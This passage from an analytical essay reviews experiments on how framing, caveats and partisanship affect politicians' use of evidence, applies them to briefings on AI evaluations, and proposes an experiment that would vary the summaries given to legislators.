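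Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculated that someone with these habits who read six studies would think the programme raised enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, when the same studies should have led them to 4.1. Their range of uncertainty would also be 31% too narrow. Participants handled uncertainty better when they saw the number of people in a study instead of the equivalent confidence interval.

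In another part of the experiment, participants divided a small fund of real money between cash payments to families, school meals and further research, knowing that Vivalt and Coville would carry out one person's choice. This time they saw results from real studies. Seeing estimates one point higher raised the share for cash payments by 7.1 percentage points. Seeing wider confidence intervals cut that share by 8.4 points and raised the share for further research by 5.7 points.

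The uncertainty therefore shifted about as much money as the result did, even though participants gave it too little weight when they estimated effects. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that leaving out a caveat can change a decision. However, the participants were unusually interested in evaluation, and many were attending workshops about it. A minister reading a submission late at night may respond differently to a margin of error.

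### Wording and political opinions

Politicians are about as sensitive to wording as the aid officials who chose between two treatments for a disease. *Behavioural Government*, by Hallsworth, Egan and colleagues, reports results for 194 politicians who faced the same kind of choice in a hypothetical case. It was produced by the Behavioural Insights Team, which the British government set up in 2010 to apply psychology to policy. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 42% of the politicians chose the riskier one, compared with 80% when they were described in terms of deaths. That gap of 38 points compares with 43 points for officials and 50 for students.

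Political opinions can affect how politicians read even simple evidence. Hallsworth and colleagues describe a study in which Danish politicians had to say whether a public or a private school was performing better. Among the strongest supporters of public services, 92% answered correctly when the public school was better, but only 56% did when the private school was better, which is hardly better than guessing. Baekgaard's *The role of evidence in politics* covers experiments on the same question with 954 Danish politicians. They came from local councils across the country's 98 municipalities, according to Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*.

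Christensen and Moynihan tested whether explaining their reasoning makes politicians rely less on their political attitudes, by asking some people to write an argument for their answer. Politicians who did this relied on their attitudes more, although members of the public relied on them less, perhaps because politicians get a lot of practice at defending positions they already hold. Requiring ministers to publish reasons for their decisions could still be useful, because others can check the reasons, but it won't necessarily make ministers read the evidence more fairly.

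### What officials know and politicians need

The experiments so far mostly used information from researchers. In *How bureaucrats shape political decisions*, Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021) studied the relationship between politicians and their own officials in five political systems. They reasoned that officials can influence decisions through information only if officials are willing to use it this way, politicians rely on it, and its presentation affects what politicians want. They found evidence for all three conditions.

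Officials may not admit to steering politicians, so Blom-Hansen and colleagues used a list experiment. Each official sees a list of statements and says how many they agree with, but not which ones. A randomly chosen group sees the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the average answer is 2.0 statements for the shorter list and 2.6 for the longer one, about 60% of officials agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell which ones. The method estimates what share of officials are willing to steer a politician, but not how often they do it.

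Politicians may not want to admit how much they depend on officials. Blom-Hansen and colleagues gave politicians an online board with information from several sources and recorded what they chose to open. They also tested whether changing how information was presented changed politicians' preferences. A related conference paper, *Information and trust in political-administrative systems*, distinguishes two ways to change the presentation. An official can describe the same fact in positive or negative terms, or highlight some facts and not others. Most of the changes in the AI cases were of the second kind.

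In *Shaping Political Preferences*, Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2016) gave 1,205 Danish local politicians different amounts of information about costs. They argue that information can change politicians' preferences regardless of how powerful the person supplying it is. Rank can still matter in practice, as Amazon's warning to the Treasury secretary about Fable 5 showed.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues begin their 2021 paper with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy preferred a limited air strike on the Soviet missiles, but the Air Force told him that only a massive attack would work, so he chose a naval blockade instead. Civilian experts later found that a limited strike would have been realistic. If this account is right, a mistaken briefing changed Kennedy's decision, possibly for the better.

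### E-mails about AI policy

One experiment did involve AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think-tank to e-mail more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. Some offices received a story about AI and others expert information. The control group got only basic background about the think-tank and a link to its website, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The e-mails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics.

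Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended an online seminar. Engagement was 28% higher than in the control group among offices that received expert information, and 34% higher among those that received a story. They concluded that the two worked equally well. Whether an e-mail emphasised ethics or the economy also made no difference.

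These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 3% of offices had clicked on the control e-mail, an increase of 34% would bring the figure to about 4%. Clicks are also weak evidence of how a legislator will vote, because an assistant may have clicked instead, and some people open a link because they expect to disagree with it.

The experiment still helps answer a question raised by Casagrande's test tubes, which is whether a vivid story sways politicians more than technical evidence does. A story can attract attention to a technical subject, but here it had no clear advantage over expert information. Danish politicians were also willing to look at figures. In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?* (2024), researchers e-mailed more than 6,000 candidates for office and offered each a report that highlighted one of four kinds of information. About 27% opened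 the report when it highlighted statistics, and almost exactly the same share did when it highlighted public opinion.

Figures may also have more effect when they come with a story. Niederdeppe, Roh and Dreisbach (2015) showed 496 state legislators material about American neighbourhoods where healthy food is hard to buy. A map of the problem seemed to affect their responses only when it came with a story about an individual. If the same is true of AI, seeing the test tubes might have made the White House officials pay more attention to a table of Gryphon's scores.

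### Why the effects differ

The effects vary widely, partly because the experiments measured different things.

| Study | What participants did | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Zelizer | Chose whether to cosponsor real bills | From 8.1% to 13.5% |
| Hjort and colleagues | Chose whether their town would send tax reminders | About 10 points more among those who attended |
| Vivalt and Coville | Divided a small real fund | 7 to 8 points of funding |
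| Schiff and Schiff | Clicked links or joined a seminar | 28% to 34% more engagement |
| Hallsworth and colleagues | Chose a treatment for an imaginary disease | 38 points between two wordings |

The largest effect comes from the experiment about an imaginary disease, where participants had no experience, no political commitments and nothing to lose. The effects are smaller where the choice was real. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the gap, but four conditions probably matter.

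Briefings seem to have more influence on new issues. Schiff and Schiff got more engagement in states with less experience of AI. They ran their experiment in late 2021, according to The Living Library, which was about a year before ChatGPT appeared. In Vivalt and Coville's study, people who already knew the research on a programme typically changed their minds less. But parties may take sides as an issue becomes familiar. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff used a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies to examine how partisanship develops on new issues. Early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan, but later developments raised the question of whether that would last.

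Strong opinions also reduce the effect of evidence, but only when the evidence bears on them. The Danish politicians misread results about public and private schools, which parties have argued about for decades. Hjort and colleagues found no such bias among Brazilian officials who read about programmes for young children. The officials had opinions about how well the programmes worked, but probably did not see the subject as a test of political loyalty.

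The effect of a policy's cost is harder to assess, because almost all of these experiments offered politicians something cheap to do. Hjort and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether information has the same effect on difficult and expensive policies. The effect is probably smaller, because a mayor who believes in an expensive programme still has to find the money for it.

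Finally, nobody in these experiments argued against the briefings. Zelizer's legislators heard from no veterans' lobbyists, and the Brazilian mayors heard no case that reminder letters fail. In real politics, a company or a colleague may contradict an official's briefing soon afterwards. The experiments may therefore overstate how much an ordinary briefing on a contested subject influences politicians.

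### What this suggests for AI evaluations

None of these experiments tested a summary of an AI evaluation, so what they suggest about one is inference.

A summary should have the most influence when a capability is new and politicians haven't yet taken a position on it. This was true of biological risk from chatbots in April 2023. By the summer of 2026, British ministers had spent months defending voluntary testing in public, so another summary, even a well-written one, was unlikely to change their minds about a law. It could still have affected smaller decisions, such as whether to write to companies or pay for more tests.

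Secrecy should increase the influence of whoever writes the summary, because outsiders can't contradict it. This applies more to the NSA's classified benchmark than to tests of a released model, which companies and independent researchers can repeat.

The US issued its order against Anthropic's models within about a day of a warning from Amazon, even though high-stakes decisions should be harder to influence. Officials had reportedly been considering action against Anthropic for weeks. This fits Zelizer's finding that information has the most effect on people already inclined to act on it.

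The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI evaluations. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, good news meant that an aid programme worked better than expected. A high score on a hacking test is good news for a minister who wants AI to transform the economy but bad news for one responsible for hospital computers, and the same minister may fit both descriptions.

To report uncertainty, officials should probably write "three of ten attempts" instead of "30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 60%". The first is shorter, and both Brazilian officials and the participants in Vivalt and Coville's study paid some attention to sample size. But people also tend to trust small samples too much, so officials should add that the result could easily be due to luck.

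### A direct test

Researchers could test this directly by giving real decision makers different summaries of the same evaluation. Take the invented test in which a model copied a protected file from a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The summaries could differ in three ways:

- **Caveat:** half mention that nobody was defending the network.
- **Wording:** half report that the model succeeded in three attempts, and half that it failed in seven.
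- **Recommendation:** half propose a review of hospital networks.

Combining these gives eight versions, all accurate. Two comparison groups would also be useful, one given the full technical report and the other only press cuttings. Half of all participants could also receive a note in which the company argues that the result is unimportant, to test how much this weakens the briefing's effect.

There aren't enough ministers for such an experiment, so the participants would have to be members of parliaments, political advisers and senior officials. Each would estimate the chance that the model could break into a well-defended hospital network. They would then divide real money between protecting hospitals, further testing and an unrelated purpose. As in Vivalt and Coville's study, the researchers would carry out one participant's choice.

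Recruiting enough politicians is a problem. Suppose half of the participants who don't see the caveat put most of the money into hospitals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference, researchers would need about 390 people with the caveat and 390 without it. They could use the same 780 people to test the wording and the recommendation, because half would see each version. But the House of Commons has only 650 members, and most would be too busy to take part. To detect an effect as large as the 38 points in the disease problem, researchers would need only about 50 people.

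Studying several decisions per politician, as Zelizer did, could help with this. In that experiment, 76 legislators each faced 16 bills, which produced 1,216 decisions to compare. A hundred politicians who each read eight summaries of different evaluations would produce 800. The politicians might notice what the researchers were varying, so the summaries would also need to differ in other ways.

The researchers would also have to avoid misleading anyone about a real danger. They could use an older evaluation that few participants would recognise, and send each participant the full report as soon as they answered. Repeating the experiment in a quiet month and just after a major cyber attack would show how much timing matters.

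If the caveat changed participants' estimates but not how they spent the money, that would suggest politics or cost matters more than the details of a briefing. If it changed both, officials could influence policy by deleting a caveat, even if they didn't intend to. If it changed only spending, that would be harder to explain, though participants might have become less comfortable acting on the result.

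People may still answer more carefully when they know researchers are watching. To address this, AISI could offer randomly chosen MPs private briefings on several evaluations, as Zelizer did with bills. Researchers could count the parliamentary questions those MPs asked and the amendments they signed. This would measure the effect of a whole briefing but not the effect of a missing caveat, because a government institute could hardly withhold a known caveat from half of the MPs it briefed.
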